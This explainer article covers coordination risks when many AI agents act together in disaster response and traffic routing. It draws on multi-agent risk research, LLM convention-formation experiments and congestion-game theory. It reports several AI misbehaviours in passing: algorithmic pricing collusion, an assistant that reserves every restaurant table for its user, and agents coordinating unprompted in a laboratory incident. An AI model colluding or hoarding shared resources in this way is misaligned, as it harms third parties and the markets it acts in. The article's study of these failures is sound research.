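# Coordination and failure risks when many AI agents interact in disaster response and traffic optimisation

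## What the systems are and how groups of agents can fail

Cities and emergency services increasingly let software decide when a traffic light changes, which street a driver takes or where a drone flies next. Computer scientists call such software an agent if it observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out with some autonomy and then observes again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop. Under that definition, a driverless car and a simple rule-based controller are both agents. An LLM agent makes its decisions using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

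A multi-agent system is several agents whose actions affect one another. It can arise without planning, as when two rival taxi fleets share a street. A swarm is a large group whose members act mostly on local information, with no central planner directing each one. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A fire department's drones all have the same principal, while almost every car on a motorway has a different one. Emergent behaviour is a group-wide pattern that no agent was instructed to produce, such as a traffic jam that forms without an accident.

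### Three ambulances and two closed roads

Who decides what in such a group matters a great deal, and a small example shows why. A flood has closed two roads in a town with three ambulances and three injured people, X, Y and Z. One closure lies between ambulance 1 and Z, the other between ambulance 3 and Y, so both trips now need a detour. The driving times in minutes are:

| | to X | to Y | to Z |
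|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance 1 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Ambulance 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Ambulance 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

Under central control, one dispatch computer receives every position and every road report and gives all the orders. It can compare the six possible pairings. The best sends ambulance 1 to Y, 2 to X and 3 to Z, for 20 minutes of driving in total, even though ambulance 1 is the closest to X. But the plan depends on complete and accurate reports. If news of the first closure never arrives, the computer's map still puts ambulance 1 three minutes from Z. The best plan on that map sends 1 to Z, 2 to Y and 3 to X, for an estimated total of 17 minutes, but the actual driving takes at least 29. If the computer or the radio fails, no ambulance has any orders.

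Under decentralised control, each ambulance chooses for itself. If each follows the rule "drive to the nearest patient", all three go to X, and two arrive to find the patient already in care. But no single breakdown can stop all three, and a single radio message fixes most of the problem. Once ambulance 1 announces that it is taking X, the nearest remaining patient is Y for ambulance 2 and Z for ambulance 3, and the total is 21 minutes.

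Hierarchical control places coordinators between the top level and the individual agents. One coordinator might manage ambulances 1 and 2 and patients X and Y on the north bank of a river, while another manages ambulance 3 and patient Z on the south bank. In this case, the two coordinators would find the 20-minute plan. If all three patients had been on the north bank, ambulance 3 would have stood idle until someone above both coordinators moved it.

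*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives reasons for using many agents that amount to coverage, speed and redundancy. Some jobs have parts that must happen in different places at the same time, some are too complex for one agent to manage in full, and if one agent fails, another may still succeed. The finals of a wildfire competition in June 2026 required both coverage and speed. Each system had to detect, verify and respond to fires across 700 square kilometres within ten minutes, according to the University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska*. Redundancy is the least reliable of the three benefits because it depends on agents failing independently. If three drones each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand when their failures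 are independent, but one time in ten when the cause is a fault in software they share.

### Agents on the road

AI agents are already in daily use in traffic. Navigation apps choose routes for millions of drivers, each app serving its own user. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and each company directs its own fleet.

Signal controllers are the oldest of the three. SCOOT and SCATS, which date from the last century, adjust the timing of lights from sensor readings, following rules that engineers set in advance. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that cities worldwide use them. Newer controllers use machine learning instead. CoLight uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, and lets neighbouring junctions exchange information. LLMLight has a language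 model reason about the queues and pick the next green phase. Researchers have developed and compared both mainly in traffic simulators rather than on real streets.

### Agents in disasters

Claims about disaster response need more care, because "AI drone" can mean a drone that flies itself or one that a person pilots, with a camera and some software. Much of what emergency services use today is not an agent by the loop test.

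Small drones themselves are routine. *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) counts at least 16 disasters with documented operational use, from Hurricane Katrina onwards. Some cities now keep them on standby for ordinary emergencies. FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026) reports that drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, leave three docking stations in as little as 20 seconds and show firefighters the scene before they commit equipment.

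The best-documented AI in this field analyses drone imagery after it has been collected. Drone teams at recent disasters brought back between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day, more than experts on the scene could look through. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes the first operational use of a program that labels damaged buildings in such images, after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The program processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and people inspected every output before emergency managers received it. Because it does not act and then observe the results, it is a tool that agents might one day use, not an agent itself.

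A later version took part in a full-scale exercise in May 2026, where 23 drone teams from Florida and Missouri learned to send imagery to a central cell in Tallahassee. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) call the program's building assessment mature because it scored 0.834, meaning that it labelled about 83% of buildings correctly. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, and a program that always answered "no damage" would have scored roughly 0.90. They also acknowledge that exercises test the workflow well but the model poorly. The program marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged when about 5% was, and the team judged its road assessment not ready for use.

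Firefighting drones are at the pilot stage. Zander (2026), in *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones*, reports that Aspen, Colorado, is the first place to try large drones that drop water or retardant with AI assistance, and that their effectiveness is still an open question. San Bernardino County in California has bought five. They will start work in 2027, according to Ryan (2026) in *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones*, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload* implies that they are already in use. One pilot is meant to supervise all five, which leaves much of the coordination to software. In the Alaskan competition, the finalists' systems had to find and suppress fires with no human intervention, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap*.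 This was a two-week field trial on a site prepared for it.

Responders to floods in Asia have used larger numbers of machines. DroneXL's *Nepal Asks Abroad For Cargo Drones As China Flies 47 Next Door* (2026) reports 47 Chinese drones in the air after one flood, and China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026) reports that drones restored mobile networks in Guangxi and robotic boats replaced rescuers in dangerous water. Each drone may have had its own pilot, so neither case is evidence of machines coordinating among themselves. Rescue teams have also sent ground robots into collapsed buildings for decades, but a person usually steers them. Robot teams that divide up a search on their own are mostly found in simulators and at test sites.

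Emergency call centres use dispatch software every day. It typically recommends a vehicle, and a person confirms the choice. Language models have a smaller role. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI4Fire* that fire agencies have begun to answer the public with chatbots and to test generative tools for operations. The researchers also tested six leading models on a task close to crew assignment. The models had to predict how many personnel a wildfire would have the next day, on 300 examples from past fires. The simple rule of repeating today's number gave an average error of 14.6% of the fire's usual staffing. The models' errors ranged from 15.7% to 19.3%, and for five of the six they grew when the prompt included similar past fires. A purpose-built statistical model only matched the simple rule, so the task may leave little room for improvement. Each model worked alone in these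 tests. Groups of LLM planners have directed crews together only in simulation. Even in business, systems designed for several agents to coordinate were rare when Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks and online marketplaces in mid-2026.

### Why good agents can make a bad group

In the flooded town, each ambulance followed a sensible rule, but two of the three wasted their trip. This happened partly because the value of sending ambulance 2 to X depends on whether ambulance 1 is already on its way there. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the three ambulances' choices and C(a₁, a₂, a₃) the resulting harm to the town. Because the choices interact, C cannot be split into a sum of separate terms, f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₂) + f₃(a₃). With such a split, each ambulance could minimise its own term to make the total as low as possible, and testing each one alone would be enough. Without it, no test of ambulance 2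 by itself can reveal the problem.

Reid and colleagues conclude that organisations have to govern the system of interacting agents as well as the individual agents. Testing single agents still removes some of the risk, since many group failures begin as one agent's error and then spread. Hammond and colleagues argue that agents can produce disastrous results together even when they are capable, have very similar goals and are aligned, meaning that each acts as its principal wants.

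They sort the failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together, as when three ambulances drive to one patient. Two tow-truck companies that both want the fee for one wreck don't have the same goal, because only one can get it. Driverless cars from rival companies nearly share a goal, because a crash would hurt both far more than pushing ahead could help either. But a driving experiment in the same report found that cars following different conventions can still block an emergency vehicle.

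Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome short of the Pareto frontier, where another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Conflict need not involve hostility. One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Two counties' dispatch programs would cause the same kind of harm, with more at stake, if each reserved every spare fire crew in the region.

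Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. It matters least in traffic and rescue work, where cooperation is usually the aim, but rival taxi fleets that set fares by algorithm could collude. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, while conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems become more capable. The drop in miscoordination seems plausible for traffic, but in disasters it depends on a working network, which is often the first thing to fail. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, drone imagery overwhelmed the mobile and satellite links, and staff carried hard drives to the emergency centres by hand.

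Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. Three are especially relevant to traffic and disaster response. The first is information asymmetry, where one agent has information that another needs. The flooded town lost at least nine minutes because the road report was missing, although the dispatch computer calculated correctly. At the 2026 exercise, the damage program took three and a half minutes on average to produce each map, but sending a map to the person who ran the program took around an hour, even with the phone network intact.

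Network effects come from how agents are connected. An error can pass from one agent to the next. Agents built on the same model can also share its faults, which is one way a whole robotaxi fleet may stop at once. If the exercise's faulty road map had gone unchecked to several route planners, they might all have avoided the same usable roads.

The remaining factor is destabilising dynamics, in which agents keep reacting to one another and the reactions grow or repeat in a cycle. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that automated trading programs did not start the fall but contributed to it faster than people could intervene. In theory, agents that learn can have the same problem. With Q-learning, a standard method, an agent learns from rewards which action to take. An agent learning alone will find the best policy under modest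 conditions, but several agents with differing goals may never settle into stable behaviour, because each one's learning changes the environment that the others are learning about.

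## How large groups of agents settle on shared behaviour

Agents that keep reacting to one another can end up in a cycle, but they can also settle on a convention that nobody chose for them. A convention is a habit that a group shares even though another would have served just as well, like shaking hands. Drivers need a convention when two cars meet at a gap wide enough for only one of them. It hardly matters which car goes first, as long as both drivers expect the same thing.

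### The naming game

The standard model of how conventions form is the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for something. In the classic version, each agent keeps a list of names. When two agents meet, one says a name from its list. If the listener doesn't have that name, it adds it. If the listener does, the two have matched, and both delete all their other names.

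Suppose agents A and D start with the name Q, while B and C start with M. A says Q to B, which now has both names. C then says M to B, and because B already has M, both keep only M. Next, C says M to A, which adds it, and B says M to A, which deletes Q. After D hears M twice, all four agents agree. This takes six meetings, each between two agents. But if D had said Q to B in the second meeting, Q would have led by three agents to one. Chance in the early meetings can decide the outcome, because a name held by more agents is matched more often, and each match makes both agents delete any other names they have.

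### Language models that agree on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced these fixed rules with language models. Randomly paired agents each chose a letter at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings but never mentioned a wider group, so its only incentive was to match its current partner. Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from still agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models, they agreed within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents took about as long.

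Luck mattered less here than in the classic game. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each letter about half the time. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker, because M won in 26 of its 40 groups, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

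The bias came from how agents reacted to their memories. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99% of the time, and after one mismatch it switched 97% of the time. Neither reaction favours a letter, since two mismatched agents that both switch just swap letters. The bias appeared at the third meeting, where agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore gained a few agents, which made matches on M more common and led more agents to choose it.

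Testing an agent's choices with every possible memory can reveal this bias, which a test of its first choice alone would miss. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after every possible history of five meetings. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups, which takes far less computation than querying a model at each meeting. Across eleven pairs of words, groups sometimes amplified a preference that single agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference that single agents lacked. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

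Chance mattered less as groups grew, until they chose the same word every time. Two Llama agents were enough for this with one pair of words, while Qwen needed about 10,000 agents with one pair. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "old" or "young". In a statement from their university, City St George's, the researchers conclude that testing a single group size is not enough, because behaviour can become qualitatively different as a group grows.

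### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how stable a group's convention was. They started with groups in full agreement and added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that makes the rest switch.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
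| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside push. In experiments with people, the critical mass was about 25%, so some of these groups were much easier to convert than human groups and others were much harder. The counts are rough because they come from ten runs per setting, and only three for Llama 3.

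In all these experiments any agent could meet any other, but real agents often have a few regular contacts. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same stored probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When each agent had only four contacts, agreement took up to twelve times as long, and groups could settle on a different option. GPT-4o groups that chose "she" when everyone could meet mostly chose "he" in the sparse network.

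The position of the committed agents mattered even more for the critical mass. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. A test in which every agent meets every other can therefore make a group look safer than it is. With committed agents placed at random, the critical mass needed to overturn Phi-4's favoured word fell from 29% in a fully connected group to 13% in the sparse network. For Llama, it rose from 24% to 31%, so the effect of network structure depends on the model.

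### How large a group can agree

An agent in the naming game learns about the group one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent everyone else's choice. Half the agents started with option k and half with option z. At each step, the program gave a randomly chosen agent the list of the others' choices and asked which option it supported. Agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

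Let m be the lead of option k, meaning the number of agents that support k minus the number that support z, divided by the group size N. A tie gives m = 0, and full agreement on k gives m = 1. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose k closely followed one rule:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the majority attracts each agent. An agent chooses either side with equal probability when β = 0, but at a very high β it joins the larger side even if that side leads by a single agent.

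If every agent chooses k with probability P, the new lead is on average P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(βm). The lead therefore stops changing when m = tanh(βm). Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the group's average rather than to particular neighbours. It also describes how atoms line up in a magnet. A tie (m = 0) is always a solution, and there are other solutions, in which one option keeps a lasting lead, only when β is above 1.

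Two groups of 100 agents show the difference. For simplicity, all agents in a group choose again at the same time. In the first group, β is 0.8 and 75 agents support k, so the lead m is 0.5. After one round the lead is tanh(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.38, or 69 supporters. The number then falls to 65, 62 and eventually about 50. In the second group, β is 2 and only 55 agents support k, so m is 0.1. After one round the lead is tanh(2 × 0.1) = 0.20, or 60 supporters. The number then climbs to 69, 82, 93 and 97, and levels off at 98.

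Group size matters because each agent occasionally picks the unpopular option, even when nearly everyone agrees. With β = 2 this happens about 2% of the time, which explains the two remaining dissenters. The share of dissenters is close to e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) of them at any moment. That number drops below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is the researchers' condition for full agreement. For 100 agents the threshold is 2.3, so β = 2 falls short and β = 3 is enough. Larger groups take only slightly longer to agree when β is above the threshold, but below it the expected time grows exponentially with group size, so in practice a large group never agrees.

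For most models β also fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo limit is somewhat uncertain because the researchers timed only one run at 1,000 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to agree in any of 20 simulations with 50 agents.

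When asked for the more common letter in nearly even lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly 80% of the time. Poor counting therefore does not explain why it failed to join the majority.

*Science Advances* published this work in August 2026, but the models in it date from 2024 or earlier. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that β stayed level or rose slightly with group size. The threshold rises slowly with size, so a constant β of 3.75, for example, would be enough for about 1,800 agents to reach agreement. With current models, a group that agrees too readily is probably a bigger concern than one that cannot agree.

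### Agents that take different roles

Some tasks require agents to act differently from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked each agent in groups of ten to guess a whole number so that the group's guesses would add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of their group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

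Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 64 and all ten agents guess 6, the total of 60 is too low. If all ten then guess 7, the total of 70 is too high, and they can alternate between the two totals forever. They succeed if, say, four agents stay at 7 and six stay at 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Lasting differences between agents were more common with personas than with rules alone, and most common with the added instruction.

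Such differences could arise by coincidence, and agents that all hear "too high" will move together without any coordination. Riedl therefore looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide jointly but none provides alone. For example, if two switches control one lamp, you need to know the positions of both to tell whether the lamp is on. To see how much apparent synergy chance would produce, Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. The first swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any steady roles. The second shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserves its own habits but breaks its timing with the others. Riedl also removed trends over time and compared the groups with a baseline without coordination between agents.

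Signs of synergy remained in all three conditions, but the combined guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error better than chance only when the agents were told to think about others. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for this kind of test whenever someone describes a team of agents as more than the sum of its parts.

The practical gain was small, and success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Synergy was associated with better results only when the agents were also aligned on the goal. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many groups. In one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the usual 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The method can therefore support a claim about a type of team, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information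 decomposition* recommends, but it could hardly certify a particular team. Reasoning about others also has a drawback. Some agents built on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got stuck in endless loops while trying to interpret the group's feedback, which in an emergency would be as bad as a wrong answer.

### Choices with something at stake

One objection to most of these experiments is that the choice between k and z has no consequences, whereas a drone that has just filmed smoke has a good reason to ignore the majority. De Marzo accepts much of this. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports De Marzo's view that the experiments found one precondition for teamwork but did not show that agents can manage a complicated job as a team. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026)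 includes a broader warning that LLM agents behave inconsistently in social simulations.

The 2026 experiments by De Marzo and colleagues partly answer the objection. They used 100 pairs of opinions, most of them on political and social questions, and nine models. Because agents now had preferences of their own, the rule needed another term:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The number h measures how far the agents lean towards one option regardless of the majority. If the lean is strong, the group ends up favouring that option wherever it starts. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all of them started on the other side. If the lean is weak, a large opposing majority can keep the group in a position it would not have reached from an even split. At β = 2, this can happen when h is between about −0.27 and 0.27. More than 60%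 of the opinion pairs were in the range where this can happen for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% were for GPT-5 mini.

A group can stay stuck on an opinion after the cause is gone. On one question, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, but the group kept the stubborn agents' opinion. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

So the objection holds only where agents have a strong reason to prefer one option. Even these experiments involved opinions rather than observations, and agents lost nothing by being wrong. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to real work, reporting that group behaviours arose often in simulated workflows where agents competed for resources or handed tasks to one another. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents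 also coordinated without prompting in a 2026 incident at an AI laboratory. An experiment without a right answer is still a fair model for traffic choices that are arbitrary, such as which of two cars should reverse out of a narrow lane.

### What this could mean for drones and vehicles

None of these experiments involved drones or vehicles, so applying their results to either is inference. In a hypothetical search, 40 drones are each controlled by an LLM agent that sees where the others are heading and picks one of two equally promising valleys. The best split is 20 and 20. With β = 2, a chance split of 22 and 18 would grow until about 39 drones were searching the same valley. With β below 1, the drones would stay roughly evenly split, but they would also fail to agree on a shared radio channel. The same general tendency to follow the majority therefore cannot both spread the drones out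 and get them to agree on a channel. Assigning the valleys by a fixed rule would be safer, or at least testing whether instructions like Riedl's make the drones spread out.

Drones in mountains may also receive messages only from their nearest neighbours, with one relay drone connecting the rest. If the results on hubs apply here, a relay that keeps repeating an outdated search order could mislead far more of the group than a drone at the edge with the same fault.

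Traffic law already settles who goes first at most junctions, and it should work like a large h. Conventions have more room to form where the law is vague, for instance when a parked van leaves one lane for traffic in both directions. If cars learned from one another how to handle such places, a trial with five cars might produce a different habit from a fleet of 5,000, just as Llama's preference reversed at six agents. Rival fleets would also mix different models, whereas each group in these convention experiments consisted of copies of one model, which tend to choose alike. Human drivers might change their habits too. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that LLM agents can, through many small adaptations, shift the conventions people settle on, and that the result may look from outside as if people had agreed on it by themselves.

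## What happens when many agents choose the same road or resource

In the convention experiments, an agent did better when more of the others made the same choice. On a road the opposite is true, because every extra car slows the rest. Economists and computer scientists study such situations as congestion games. Each agent picks from resources such as roads, charging points or helicopter pads, and each resource gets worse for its users as more agents pick it.

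A congestion game is in equilibrium when no driver acting alone could save time by switching routes. All the routes in use between two places then take equally long, and no unused route is faster. Travel can still be much slower than it would be under the best assignment of drivers to routes.

### How sensible route choices waste time

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes six minutes with 100 drivers and an hour with all 1,000. Since the narrow road is never slower, everyone ends up on it, and the average trip takes an hour. If 500 drivers took the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other 500 would need only half an hour. The average would be 3/4 of an hour, the lowest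 possible. The average trip at equilibrium is therefore 4/3 as long as it could be. No driver would be worse off with the even split, but it doesn't last, because anyone on the wide road can save almost half an hour by switching.

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every trip longer. In a standard version of his paradox, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The sections from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. Each of the other two sections always takes 45 minutes. At equilibrium 2,000 drivers use each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

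Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 do, each narrow section takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 80. Nobody gains by going back, because either old route would take 85 minutes. The link could have helped slightly if only 500 drivers used it, with an average trip of 64.7 minutes, but someone would have to keep the other 3,500 off it.

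The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss as the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. It is 4/3 in Pigou's example and about 1.24 in Braess's. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size, provided that each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic (ax + b, with a and b not negative) and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. When each agent is big enough to affect travel times by itself, the limit rises to 5/2, as Sakos (2025) explains in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*.

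Without the linear condition, total travel time at equilibrium can exceed the best possible total by any factor. If Pigou's narrow road stays almost as fast as an empty road until it is nearly full and then jams, a planner could keep a few drivers off it and give almost everyone a quick trip, while the equilibrium trip still takes an hour. Real roads slow down sharply near capacity, so 4/3 is not a safe ceiling for them. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a weaker guarantee that covers such roads, which is that the equilibrium total is never more than the best possible total for twice as many drivers.

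The typical loss can be much smaller than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) calculated the price of anarchy for a standard model of the roads in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. There was no loss up to about 37,000 trips an hour, some loss at intermediate demand, and a shrinking loss as traffic became very heavy.

### Advice that arrives late

All these results assume that drivers have settled into an equilibrium, and navigation advice can prevent that. Suppose 1,000 vehicles choose every morning between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of vehicles on that road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. One morning 520 vehicles choose road A and 480 choose road B, so the trip takes 61.6 minutes on A and 58.4 on B. The next morning an app sends all 1,000 to B because B was faster. The trip on B now takes 100 minutes,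 while A would have taken 20. The app therefore sends everyone to A the morning after. If this continues, all the vehicles switch roads every morning and every trip takes 100 minutes.

The app's data were accurate, but they were out of date by the time the vehicles acted on them. If the vehicles left one at a time and the app counted each one immediately, it would send them to A and B in turn. If it updated its count after every 100 vehicles, one road could get up to 100 vehicles ahead. With a longer delay, more vehicles would receive the same advice.

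The delay also depends on how many vehicles use the app. If a share s of the vehicles follow it and the rest split evenly, the average trip takes 60 + 40s² minutes. With 10% of vehicles on the app, the average is 60.4 minutes, an increase nobody would notice. With half of them on it, the average is 70. All of the added delay falls on the app's users, who average 80 minutes in that case while the others still average 60. A trial with a few hundred users could miss the problem.

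### A warning that made the jam permanent

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had LLM agents choose between the same two roads. Each group had 50 agents built on GPT-5.4 mini. In each of 60 rounds, every agent chose a road and saw its own travel times from the last five rounds. The researchers varied only the message that all agents received each day.

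| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | Swung between roads, but less |
| Name of the emptier road | 64 | Stayed close to an even split |
| Name of the emptier road, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 | About 96% stayed on one road |

If every agent had flipped a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes. The swings in the first row happened without any app, because agents with the same bad experience reacted the same way.

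Agents given the warning avoided the emptier road because they expected others to crowd it, so it stayed nearly empty. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes but would have taken 26.4 if it alone had switched. This split is far from an equilibrium, yet all ten groups were still stuck when the researchers extended the runs to round 100. In other runs, the researchers replaced the warning with travel times, and nearly all the agents moved to the emptier road in the same round, which jammed that road instead.

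How bad the congestion gets depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced the average trip under the warning to 70–75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning, so more reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the problem. The prompts told all agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

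Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently took the emptier road and others avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in groups of 20 and gave every group the warning.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
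| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | about 96 | about 96 |

People learned to take the road the agents avoided. With up to ten agents, this kept the roads almost balanced, but with 15 agents there were too few people left to fill the empty road. A mathematical model in *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) gives a similar threshold. On its two routes, drivers who follow the crowd cause no loss as long as they make up less than half the traffic, because the others can compensate. If the same thing happened on real roads, people who let an agent choose their route would have the longest trips, as the agents did in the table.

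### Four remedies and what they cost

An app can send half of its users each way. On identical roads this is both fair and fast. The design of an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues happened to produce a similar split. In groups of 20 agents that received travel times, giving five of them the warning instead cut the average trip from 71 to 65 minutes, while giving it to all 20 raised the average to 95. Splitting is harder on unequal roads. In Pigou's example, the app would have to send 500 drivers on an hour-long trip while the other 500 took half an hour, and any driver with a second app could find the faster road.

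Randomising needs even less organisation, since each vehicle flips a coin to choose its road. On the two identical roads, the average trip for N vehicles is 60 + 40/N minutes, which is 62 minutes for 20 vehicles and 60.04 for 1,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the slower road. But if the roads differ, someone must know their capacities to set the odds, and a person who draws the slower road may ignore the result.

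Tolls change which road drivers prefer, so nobody has to obey an instruction. A driver who joins a road with traffic level x spends ℓ(x) travelling and adds a total of xℓ′(x) to the other drivers' travel times. Roughgarden and Tardos restate an older result that charging each driver for this added delay makes the best arrangement an equilibrium, provided that total delay on each road rises ever more steeply with traffic. In Pigou's example, the right toll is worth 30 minutes of a driver's time. The 30-minute trip on the narrow road plus the toll is then equivalent to the hour-long trip on the wide road, so drivers have no reason to leave the even split.

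No driver is better off than before once the toll is counted. The whole benefit goes to whoever collects the money, so fairness depends on how they spend it. Drivers also value time differently, and a toll that pushes a nurse onto the slow road may not change a wealthy commuter's route. A toll influences an AI agent only if its instructions require it to count money as well as travel time.

Under central assignment, one planner gives every vehicle a route. With Braess's link, the plan with the lowest total travel time gives 500 drivers a 45-minute trip and the other 3,500 a trip of 67.5 minutes. Any one of the 3,500 could save about 22 minutes by switching to the faster route, but if they all switched, everyone's trip would again take 80 minutes. A planner could rotate the fast trips among commuters over several weeks, but that doesn't help someone who makes the trip once. Minimising total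 travel time can also leave a few people with very long trips. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) therefore describes an alternative measure based on the longest trip any driver has to make. Like the dispatch computer in the flooded town, a central planner needs accurate reports and a working network.

### The El Farol problem and the minority game

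Drivers on a crowded road still get through eventually, but some resources have a hard limit. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described people who decide separately each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. If they all use the same forecast, it will be wrong, because everyone will go when it predicts an empty bar and stay home when it predicts a full one.

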